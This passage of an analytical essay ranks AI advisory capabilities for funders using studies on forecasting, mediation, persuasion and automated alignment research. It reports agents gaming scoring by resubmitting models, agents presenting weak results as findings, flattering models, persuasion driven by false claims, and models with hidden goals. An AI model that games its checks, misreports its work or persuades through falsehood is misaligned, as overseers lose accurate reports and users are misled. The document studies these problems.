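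The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of them did. The ranges were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. This is valuable in an adviser because an official can use the width of a range to decide when to commission a trial instead of relying on the prediction.

The simple rules that Vivalt compares the models with are a weak baseline, though. An economist who knows the field might do much better than those rules. Trials also tend to study programs that someone can try on part of a population, such as a cash grant or a training course. A treaty on AI or a ban on a type of model has to apply to everyone, so no trial can test predictions about its effects.

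Officials have begun buying this kind of advice anyway. The forecasting start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Telling the Future argues that a bare probability is hard for officials to use. A minister who hears that a ceasefire has a 30 percent chance of lasting also needs to know why, and what would raise the chance. An AI adviser can answer those questions immediately, but tournament scores don't show whether its explanations are right.

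Advice for a crisis is even harder to test because nobody can go back and try a different response. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are instead using Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build rival civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what it caused. This gives them an exact answer against which to check an AI system's predictions about that decision. The method could show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences, but not whether a frightened government would behave like a player in a game.

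### Help with agreements

Researchers can check fairly easily whether a mediator leaves people calmer or with a better deal. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine", a model that read a small group's opinions on a political question and drafted a statement for all the members to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not, but they had nothing to bargain over.

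In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put participants in a dispute and gave them an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion. It also sent more messages suggesting trade-offs, in which each side gives up something it cares less about. In disputes with plenty of room for such trades, the AI seemed to help people find better deals for both sides than the novices did, but this result was only marginally significant and could easily be chance.

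A study of an ordinary dispute doesn't test AI against an experienced diplomat, who would be much harder to outperform than a novice. It also doesn't test AI with negotiators for AI companies or countries, who hide information, answer to people outside the room, and worry that the other side will cheat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could help with secrecy and the fear of cheating, for example by examining confidential information without revealing it, or by acting as an arms inspector that can't leak secrets, but such a study doesn't test these uses either.

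MacAskill notes that help with agreements is one of the few capabilities a country might be glad for its rivals to have, since both sides gain from a good treaty. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt are more worried, because some coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could also start a race to threaten others first, because a threat is more frightening if the person making it can't back down.

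### Persuasion

Advice helps only if people listen to it, so an effective adviser has to be at least somewhat persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

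| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best members of the public from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Debaters who practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place still trailed it by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a company that used to collect for the charity raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

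AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

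When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about elections that are a long way off, but less so about advice, because a minister may act on a briefing the same afternoon.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed about subjective questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a model can believe something false, and its sincerity would then make the mistake more convincing. An official also usually hears from one adviser at a time, with no opponent to refute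 its claims.

People are more likely to follow advice that is fluent, fast and detailed, whether it is right or wrong. An invented example shows when this tendency helps. Suppose an official gains $10 million by following good advice and loses $30 million by following bad advice. The table gives the average result for each piece of advice the official receives.

| How often the advice is right | Official follows half of it | Official follows 90% of it | Official follows 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad |
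|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$1.0 million | +$1.8 million | +$5.4 million |
| 70% | −$1.0 million | −$1.8 million | +$3.6 million |

With these costs, advice has to be right 75 percent of the time to be worth following blindly. Making an adviser more persuasive helps only if its advice is right more often than that, and otherwise does harm. The official gains far more from being able to tell good advice from bad. Funders should therefore be wary of a project that measures success by how often officials take the advice.

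### Automated safety research

The strongest results for AI as a researcher come from problems whose solutions a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing their results.

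Each method was allowed about half an hour of training, after which a separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. A method that failed to improve the model's score on even one test got zero overall, which made it hard for the agents to succeed by tailoring the model to a single test. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults these people tackled, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly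 $130, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison. The people had one attempt and couldn't see how their idea performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored high by luck. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible methods much more cheaply than people can, once somebody has built the tests.

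They also tried having one model improve the next, which is closer to what AI companies might want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on simulated conversations covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

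In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that came without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. An agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers like any other submission. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

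The agents did all the programming without help. They also proposed research directions similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the authors later identified, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

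Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in nearly all the same ways. The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. The agents did well when they got automated feedback on their progress after every attempt, and badly when they had to judge their progress themselves.

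Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important tasks in safety research are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then train a more powerful model in the false belief that it was safe. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. An unnoticed error is worse than an obvious failure, because a developer who knows that a method has failed can still stop.

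Some agents cheat when there is a score to improve. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became the method the researchers reported. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the scoring itself.

### Philosophy, strategy and education

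Researchers have much less data on how well AI advises on philosophy or strategy, because they have no agreed answers to check its advice against. If an AI system concludes that some AI models can suffer, nobody can look up whether it is right. Cotton-Barratt suggests practicing on simpler questions with known answers, which would at least give researchers something to score. For example, they could give a model only what people knew before an old dispute was settled and see which side it favored.

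The closest evidence on strategy is discouraging. The agents in the Kirgis study were bad at deciding which problem to work on, noticing when a plan was failing and knowing when the evidence was good enough, all of which a strategist has to do. Forecasts about AI progress also have a poor record, which matters because any strategy for AI depends on how soon new capabilities will arrive. Both findings come from systems available in mid-2026, and neither shows how much an AI system could help a human strategist who kept control of the plan.

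Rapid education is easier to test, but the test has to measure what people know afterward. In the persuasion experiments, people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so a minister's satisfaction with an AI tutor is poor evidence that the tutor works.

### When advice improves a decision

Even accurate advice can leave people worse off if they use it badly. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 77 people were asked to forecast events on which a prediction market was taking bets. Some of them could use an AI model, and Ming later sorted this group by how they had used it. The errors are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50 percent every time would score 25.

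| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 5.5 |
| Prediction market | | 3.5 |

The people who wanted the AI to check their guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Overall, the 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than those without it and far worse than the AI alone.

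This evidence is suggestive at best. Two of the groups had only nine members, and people who reason well with AI may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Ming also excluded one participant whose error was negative. An average of squares can't be negative, so this raises doubts about the scoring. A larger study is in preparation.

Flattery could make this problem worse. A flattering model agrees with what the user already believes, so someone who consults it to check a guess will hear that the guess was good. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more prone to this. Training can remove some of it, but in two of Chen and colleagues' comparison runs, their full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between a small model's original score and a perfect one.

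At the lowest capability levels, an adviser makes decisions worse if it knows less than the user and sounds equally sure of everything. But an AI system can help without being better than its user. In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers whose confidence was a good or a poor guide to whether they were right. Among advisers that were each right 66 percent of the time, those whose confidence was a better guide helped people more. In another group, people were right 57 percent of the time on their own and 78 percent of the time with advice from an AI that was right only 55 percent of the time. The AI's confidence helped people tell when to follow its advice, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

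Short-range forecasting has moved beyond this level. If a system is as good as a superforecaster, most officials who overrule it will make the forecast worse, unless they have information it lacks. They also can no longer check its reasoning step by step, because it may be based on thousands of pages in several languages. They can still check its record, but a short run of successes proves little. An adviser that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 90 out of 100 right.

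An official who asks for a hundred four-month forecasts at once can check them all after four months, but checking twenty-year forecasts takes twenty years. For a moral question, there may never be a result to compare with the advice. Safety research can be harder still to check, because a method may work on every model that people can test and fail on a more capable one, and the developer might discover the failure only after training that model.

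## Ranking advisory capabilities

There is less reason to speed up an advisory capability if its mistakes stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, however important the decisions it informs. A funder therefore has to compare forecasting, where mistakes often show up within months, with capabilities that could matter more but are much harder to check.

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought suggests also asking what else would improve at the same time. He wants AI's ability to help people form accurate beliefs to improve relative to its other abilities, especially the dangerous ones. He makes three such comparisons.

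### Persuading people of what is true

Finnveden compares how well AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything, true or false. People are usually better off believing the truth, so it is better for an adviser to be more persuasive when it is right. He was encouraged by a test called Web of Lies, in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of truths than of falsehoods.

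Newer evidence is less encouraging. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI model, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned. In one experiment, the model was right in all the first four conversations with some students and wrong in all four with others. The fifth was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

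| Feedback after each conversation | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Students saw nothing | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably protect students from being misled by a fifth. Students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

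In the first conversation of two other experiments, which covered questions the students felt sure about, the model persuaded 84 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure about, arguing for the truth gave the model no advantage. This matters because people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. The participants were undergraduates answering short questions, though, and a minister with expert staff might do better.

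Making AI more persuasive in general probably won't favor the truth either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) randomly assigned persuasion strategies to models and linked persuasiveness to how much information a model supplied. The findings suggest that false claims, as well as true ones, contribute to persuasiveness.

A funder could instead improve the listener's defenses. Finnveden mentions a proposal by Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, to train AI to manipulate people under controlled conditions, study the techniques it uses, and teach people or other AI systems to recognize them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences. Both should make falsehoods less persuasive without making true claims less so, although Davidson's method also produces a manipulative model that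 somebody has to keep secure.

### Understanding the world and building technology

Finnveden also compares how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world with how useful it is for building new technology. His examples of the first are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and those of the second include coding, biological research, robotics and AI research. He suspects, without much confidence, that the world is safer if AI is further ahead in understanding than in building, because new technologies can cause accidents or help the wrong people, and better understanding could help prevent both.

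This matters to a funder only if the two can advance separately. Finnveden gives four reasons to think they can, but concedes that all of them have exceptions. The table gives examples of these exceptions.

| Building technology usually | Understanding the world usually | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Gives quick feedback from experiments | Gives slow or unclear feedback | A forecast of next month's oil price |
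| Allows precise mathematical models | Depends on rough judgment | Models of how an epidemic spreads |
| Divides into specialized parts | Combines messy evidence from many fields | A household robot |
| Is less political | Requires people to correct for political bias | Nuclear power |

The exception for feedback is the most awkward, because forecasting is his leading example of understanding and also has the best feedback. Forecasting should therefore improve through much the same training methods as coding.

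There is some evidence that AI's ability to build can get ahead of its ability to understand. Agents based on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did very well on safety problems that came with a score and badly on research questions that didn't. Finnveden wants the opposite order, and this evidence doesn't show that a funder can bring it about.

Other evidence suggests that the two mostly advance together. Ren and colleagues found that chat models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others. The best forecasting systems also run on general models. A commenter on *AI for epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects models to get better at metacognition, the ability to monitor their own reasoning. This would reduce careless answers, but the commenter expects it to help AI capabilities as well as safety.

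A funder has more control over tools, data and tests than over the models themselves, and its choice of projects matters. Finnveden recommends working out how to date old documents reliably, so that researchers can test a forecasting system on past events without showing it what happened next. This would do little for general capabilities. Research on training models with AI-generated text could also help forecasting, but he doesn't recommend it because it would be very useful for general capabilities and developers will do it anyway.

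A funder can probably advance some uses of AI for understanding without speeding up building, but should expect a project that makes the underlying model better at reasoning to speed up both. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with extra forecasting practice and one without, and compare them on forecasting and AI research.

Even if understanding could advance alone, it wouldn't always be safe. Cotton-Barratt points out in "Three types of automated alignment work" (Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, November 2026) that an AI system plotting to gain power would need to think well about new situations where nobody can check the answer. AI that helped people with strategy would need the same ability.

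### Knowledge that people can direct

Finnveden also compares the knowledge developers can use for their own goals with the knowledge an AI system can use for its goals. Suppose a company trains a model to predict share prices. The model may learn a lot about how the economy works, but the company sees only the predicted prices. If the model had goals of its own, it could pursue them using knowledge that its developers didn't know it had.

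Developers can train a model more easily toward goals that are simple to measure, such as a working product, than toward an accurate answer about whether the product might cause a catastrophe. People would then get the model's full ability on the first task but only part of it on the second. This gap would cause trouble even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap. In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise systems more capable than themselves. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a stronger model with a weaker supervisor and try to make the model outperform that supervisor. In eliciting latent knowledge, they try to get a model to report the information it has, even when nobody can directly reward it for honesty.

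In his earlier list of projects, Finnveden said he felt significantly better about drawing out abilities that models already have than about giving them new ones. A misaligned model could probably use its hidden abilities anyway, so drawing them out mostly helps the people supervising it. This reasoning seems right for advice but is less reassuring for dangerous skills, because an ability that developers have learned to draw out is also easier for a criminal to use.

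### Whether anyone can check the answer

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden returned to the subject in an April 2026 article for Forethought about a time when AI does much of the work of building advisory tools. They think model quality used to be the main obstacle, but many useful tools would now work with existing models and nobody has put in the effort to build them. Once AI supplies most of that effort, whoever can pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. It will then be harder to get people to trust the right tools and to ensure accuracy where it is hard to check.

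Their criterion is therefore whether a capability has ground truth. A tool can be fairly useful without it, because general models usually make sensible judgments. But developers who try to make the tool excellent have nothing reliable to score its answers against. They can ask people to judge the answers, but people become a growing share of the cost as AI takes over the rest of the work.

Forecasting does best on this criterion, and a good track record helps persuade people to use it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think investors are probably interested already, so they would rather see money go to data, such as models trained only on text from before a certain date. Very long-range forecasts are an exception because their answers arrive too late. For these, Finnveden suggests studying forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument lead people to accurate conclusions.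 He wants lessons that people can understand, such as how far to trust analogies, because a long prompt that nobody can interpret may stop working over longer periods.

Tools that track misinformation are harder to judge. Many factual claims are clearly true or false, but a tool that decides what counts as misleading can become enormously influential before anyone has shown that it deserves to be. Responsible organizations tend to have more of the editorial judgment and expert knowledge needed to build a good one today, but they will lose that advantage if automation makes computing power the main requirement.

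Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for an AI system to be honest, ranks lowest. An explanation can feel clarifying without being right, and people are bad at telling the difference at the time. Training a model on answers that people find helpful could therefore make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

Different parts of safety research fall at almost every point in the ranking. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is especially optimistic about automating the parts that can be checked by experiment or formal proof. He hopes that doing a great deal of this work would help people automate the conceptual parts safely. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* objects that the decisive test is too dangerous to run, because nobody can build a hostile superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct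 the design. A commenter on Carlsmith's piece notes that a company that wants more capable AI can always fall back on measures such as revenue, while safety depends on human judgment that may be faulty.

### Four ways good tools can go wrong

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe four dangers of rapid progress in tools like these, and consider the first two in this list the most serious:

- *Epistemic misalignment*: a powerful tool leads people away from the truth, and nobody notices.
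- *Trust lock-in*: people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it, and the tool's own recommendations keep them there.
- *Concentrated informational power*: whoever has the best tools uses them to gain money or influence, which pays for even better tools.
- *Dependence*: people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to reason critically for themselves.

A tool can mislead people without having hostile goals. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden imagine society handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating conscious ones, because it relied on AI tools whose philosophical advice was subtly wrong. Developers might use a second AI system to check the first, but they would need to know whether errors shrink or grow from one system to the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar argument about safety research.

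Trust lock-in seems more likely to start with a mediocre early product that praises itself and disparages its rivals than with propaganda disguised as a neutral tool. The students' behavior makes this more plausible, since they trusted the model before they had good reason to and kept trusting it when nobody corrected them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden don't think this is a reason to wait, because if cautious people stay out, somebody else will build the first tool. They recommend tools that outsiders can audit. Public-spirited organizations without much money could focus on evaluating tools, which may be cheaper than building them.

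Concentration is mainly a problem of access, and a very accurate tool makes it worse. Dependence makes the other dangers harder to escape, because fewer people can tell when a tool is wrong. Finnveden adds that until now people have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If they can hand their decisions to AI, they may lose much of their incentive to keep their own beliefs accurate.

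### How accurate an adviser has to be

The damage from misplaced trust depends on how much a bad decision costs. Suppose that following good advice gains *g* compared with deciding unaided, that following bad advice loses *l*, and that the advice is right with probability *p*. Following it is then worth this much on average:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), the break-even accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many times in a row an adviser would have to be right before luck became an unlikely explanation. An adviser with only break-even accuracy would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a run.

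| Loss from bad advice | Break-even accuracy | Correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 5 |
| 4 times the gain | 80% | 14 |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 29 |
| 99 times the gain | 99% | 299 |

An AI adviser's accuracy matters only when its advice changes the decision. Suppose an official choosing between two options is right 80 percent of the time, an AI adviser is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 26 percent of cases. The adviser is right in 18 percent of all cases where they disagree, which is about 69 percent of the disagreements. Following the adviser is then worthwhile if wrong advice loses as much as right advice gains. If it loses four times as much, the adviser would have to be right in more than 80 percent of disagreements, so its overall accuracy of 90 percent is not enough.

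The person taking the advice may also ignore losses that fall on others. If an AI company stands to gain or lose the same amount from releasing a model, it will be satisfied with advice that is right a little over half the time. But if a bad release would cause the public to lose nine times as much as the company, and only the company gains from a good one, the combined loss is ten times the gain. The advice then has to be right about 91 percent of the time for the expected gain to match the expected loss.

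The same tool can therefore be suitable for routine policy work but dangerous in a crisis. A labor ministry choosing between two training programs can drop the worse one after a year, so a mistake does about as much harm as a good choice does good. A government deciding whether a cyberattack is the start of a war may stand to lose nine times as much as it could gain, or far more, and may have no chance to reverse its decision. No government has 29 comparable crises on which to test the tool, and the tool is likely to be less accurate in a crisis because there are fewer similar cases to learn from and the other side is hiding information.

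An adviser that reports its confidence accurately could still be useful. Suppose half of its advice is right 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time, and it labels each piece accordingly. Following good advice gains $10 million. In routine work, where following bad advice loses $10 million, following everything gains an average of $6 million per piece of advice given, while following only the confident half gains $4.5 million. In a crisis, where following bad advice loses $90 million, following everything loses an average of $10 million per piece given, while following only the confident half gains $2.5 million. But if the confident half were right only 85 percent of the time in a crisis, following it would lose money too, and the official could not find this out beforehand.

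Governments may do better to use AI advisory tools when there is time to check their output. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that lets people explore the likely consequences of possible actions as realistic stories about the future. Officials could use it to look for weaknesses in an emergency plan. They would lose only a little time if a weakness turned out to be invented, and finding a real one could keep the plan from failing.

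### An illustrative ranking

The table combines these considerations for five capabilities. The scores are illustrative judgments rather than measurements. They run from 1 to 5, and a higher score always strengthens the case for speeding up the capability, so a 5 for spill-over means very little spill-over.

| Capability | Decision improved | Ground truth | Market neglect | Little spill-over | Limited harm if wrongly trusted | Total |
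|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Which dangers to prepare for (4) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Negotiation support | Which agreements to make (4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Policy analysis | How to respond to a danger (4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Conceptual research | What to aim for, and how to measure it (5) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Automated safety research | Whether a model is safe to train or release (5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

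Forecasting loses points mainly because start-ups and AI companies already work on it. Negotiation support is far from the core of AI development, but a deal that satisfies every party can still harm people outside it. Policy analysis ranks in the middle on most criteria, and trials can check only some of its predictions.

Paying to automate safety research sooner ranks last, even though a great deal depends on the research itself. Cotton-Barratt argues that the skills needed to automate experimental safety research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate research on AI capabilities. He therefore doesn't consider speeding up this automation a priority, since AI companies are on course to produce it anyway.

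The next table shows how the totals change when one criterion counts double.

| Criterion that counts double | Forecasting | Negotiation | Policy | Conceptual | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Decision improved | 23 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 17 |
| Ground truth | 24 | 21 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Market neglect | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Little spill-over | 23 | 23 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
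| Limited harm | 23 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 13 |

Forecasting, negotiation support and policy analysis take the top three places in every row, and still do if the funder ignores any one criterion or multiplies the scores instead of adding them. Their order is much less stable. Negotiation support comes first when market neglect counts double, and under equal weights, changing a single score by one point would tie it with forecasting.

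With larger changes to the weights, the group no longer ranks together. If market neglect gets triple weight, conceptual research rises to second place, behind negotiation support. If the importance of the decision gets more than six times the weight of each other criterion, conceptual research ranks first.

Some informed people would accept weights like these. Cotton-Barratt calls speeding up conceptual research "somewhat fraught", but thinks it is likely to be good overall. He thinks that anyone who automated the conceptual part of safety research well would have nearly solved the problem of making AI safe, and that even a modest speed-up might bring this about before the most dangerous systems arrive. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* argues that AI advisers with enough strategic skill might recognize that an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research is too dangerous and help people arrange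 a pause. These are strong reasons to give the decision a high score, but weaker reasons to fund the capability now, because without ground truth people might believe they had such an adviser when they didn't.

### Evidence that would change the order

The most useful evidence about forecasting would be whether the market is neglecting it. If companies are about to sell governments equally good systems anyway, forecasting's score for market neglect falls to 1 and it ties with negotiation support. Better results on conditional questions would also strengthen the case for forecasting.

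Researchers should test negotiation support with experienced negotiators who have something to hide, and measure how the deals affect people who aren't party to them. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether such tools are more likely to lead to healthy cooperation or to collusion. If the tests led mostly to collusion, negotiation support could easily lose two or three points and fall behind policy analysis. Policy analysis would gain a point or two if AI could predict the effects of laws that apply to everyone. Researchers could check this by comparing the AI's predictions with what happened in neighboring countries that adopted different rules.

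For safety research, someone could give the same automated tools to a safety team and a capabilities team and compare how much each speeds up. Even if the tools helped safety work far more, raising the spill-over score from 1 to 4, safety research would only move up to fourth place. A higher rank would also require evidence that people notice when the research reaches wrong conclusions.

Conceptual research could rise furthest. Cotton-Barratt suggests working with Talkie, a language model trained only on old texts, to find out what helps it rediscover later theoretical results. If the successful methods also worked on other questions with known answers, and people could tell good answers from bad ones, conceptual research's scores for ground truth and limited harm might both rise from 1 to 3. Its total would then be 18, level with negotiation support.

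Funders can pay for tests of a capability before they decide whether to fund the capability itself. Cotton-Barratt thinks benchmarks for conceptual research would remain useful even if direct attempts to automate it failed, because they could serve as targets for later AI systems. But AI companies could use the same benchmarks to train models that reason better in general, so a funder should decide who can see the questions before it commissions a benchmark.

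## Acting on the decision and reviewing it

Once a funder has decided to speed up a capability, it has to find out what is slowing the work. A new benchmark will help only if the lack of one is the obstacle. The obstacle may instead be a shortage of computing power, or a health department that doesn't trust the finished tool. Holding back a harmful capability, or keeping a mixed one away from the wrong users, is harder because it usually requires other people to cooperate.

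### Removing the bottleneck

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in their article for Forethought, describe several ways to speed up an AI application. The best choice depends on the bottleneck, how soon the funder needs results, and what it can influence. A funder can learn a lot by watching a few intended users try to do the job with the best existing model:

| What the funder sees | What is probably missing | What it can pay for |
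|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell reliably whether the answers are good | Data or a way to score answers | A benchmark, or a collection of known mistakes |
| The model does well only when an expert leads it through each step | Software built around the model | A program that supplies those steps |
| The answers are good but cost too much to produce for every case | Computing power | Credits for running the model |
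| The tool works but few people use it | Trust, privacy or a usable interface | Design work, privacy protection, staff training |
| The tool would help outsiders but nobody will buy it | A customer | A grant, a prize or a promise to buy |

A benchmark that a computer can score lets a model train without people, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. A respected benchmark also gives companies something to compete over. Forethought adds that an indirect approach is sometimes better. For example, a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting the data oneself, and a rough early version of a tool may persuade investors to pay for a good one.

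Software built around one model rarely lasts, but it can produce data for training later systems. Computing power is likely to matter more over time, because as AI takes over research, whoever allocates computing power will decide which applications advance. Forethought therefore recommends winning over company leaders and governments early.

The cost of computing can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Withers (2025) warns in *Tipping the Scales* that if the best AI stays expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can choose a few to target. Suppose it costs $1,000 to search one program thoroughly for flaws. A hospital group with 2,000 programs would need $2 million to search them all, but a thief could search 20 of them for $20,000 and might need only one flaw.

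AI companies have begun to subsidize defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly for patching flaws and automating repairs. But the credits pay for model use, and maintainers seem to be shorter of time than of access to models. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into a repair project called Lightwell. It has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. That is a modest number for so much money, although the project has to adapt repairs to the old versions that companies still run.

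### Paying for results

In a note for Forethought on differential AI development, MacAskill suggests that governments encourage helpful capabilities through grants, prizes or advance market commitments, or build those capabilities themselves. A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while a prize pays for a result. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets a certain standard if somebody makes one.

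These methods differ mainly in who loses money when the work fails. Suppose the epidemic warning system from the earlier example, which costs $10 million to build and would sell to hospitals for $6 million, has only a 50 percent chance of working. The company can expect $3 million from hospitals, so it needs a $7 million grant to break even, or a government promise to pay $14 million if the system works. Either way, the government pays $7 million on average and outsiders gain $10 million on average. With the promise, though, the government pays nothing if the system fails.

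A promise to pay later won't help a small company that can't borrow $10 million to start work. The promise also needs a standard that is hard to game. MacAskill suggests technical benchmarks, but a warning system could pass a benchmark and still send a health department more false alarms than it can handle. A government could guard against this by holding back part of the payment until several departments have used the system for a year.

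### Licensing dangerous training runs

Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control over all training above a certain amount of computing power. MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. He would give the project a monopoly only on training that both exceeds the computing limit and aims at one of two kinds of AI. The first is AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, which he considers the most worrying capability because it could greatly speed up all other AI progress. The second is AI that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

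MacAskill describes two versions of a limit on AI training runs. In one, a company needs permission for any training run above the limit. It gets permission if it is trustworthy, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the other, nobody needs permission, but it is illegal to build a model above the limit that meaningfully improves this automation. He considers the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

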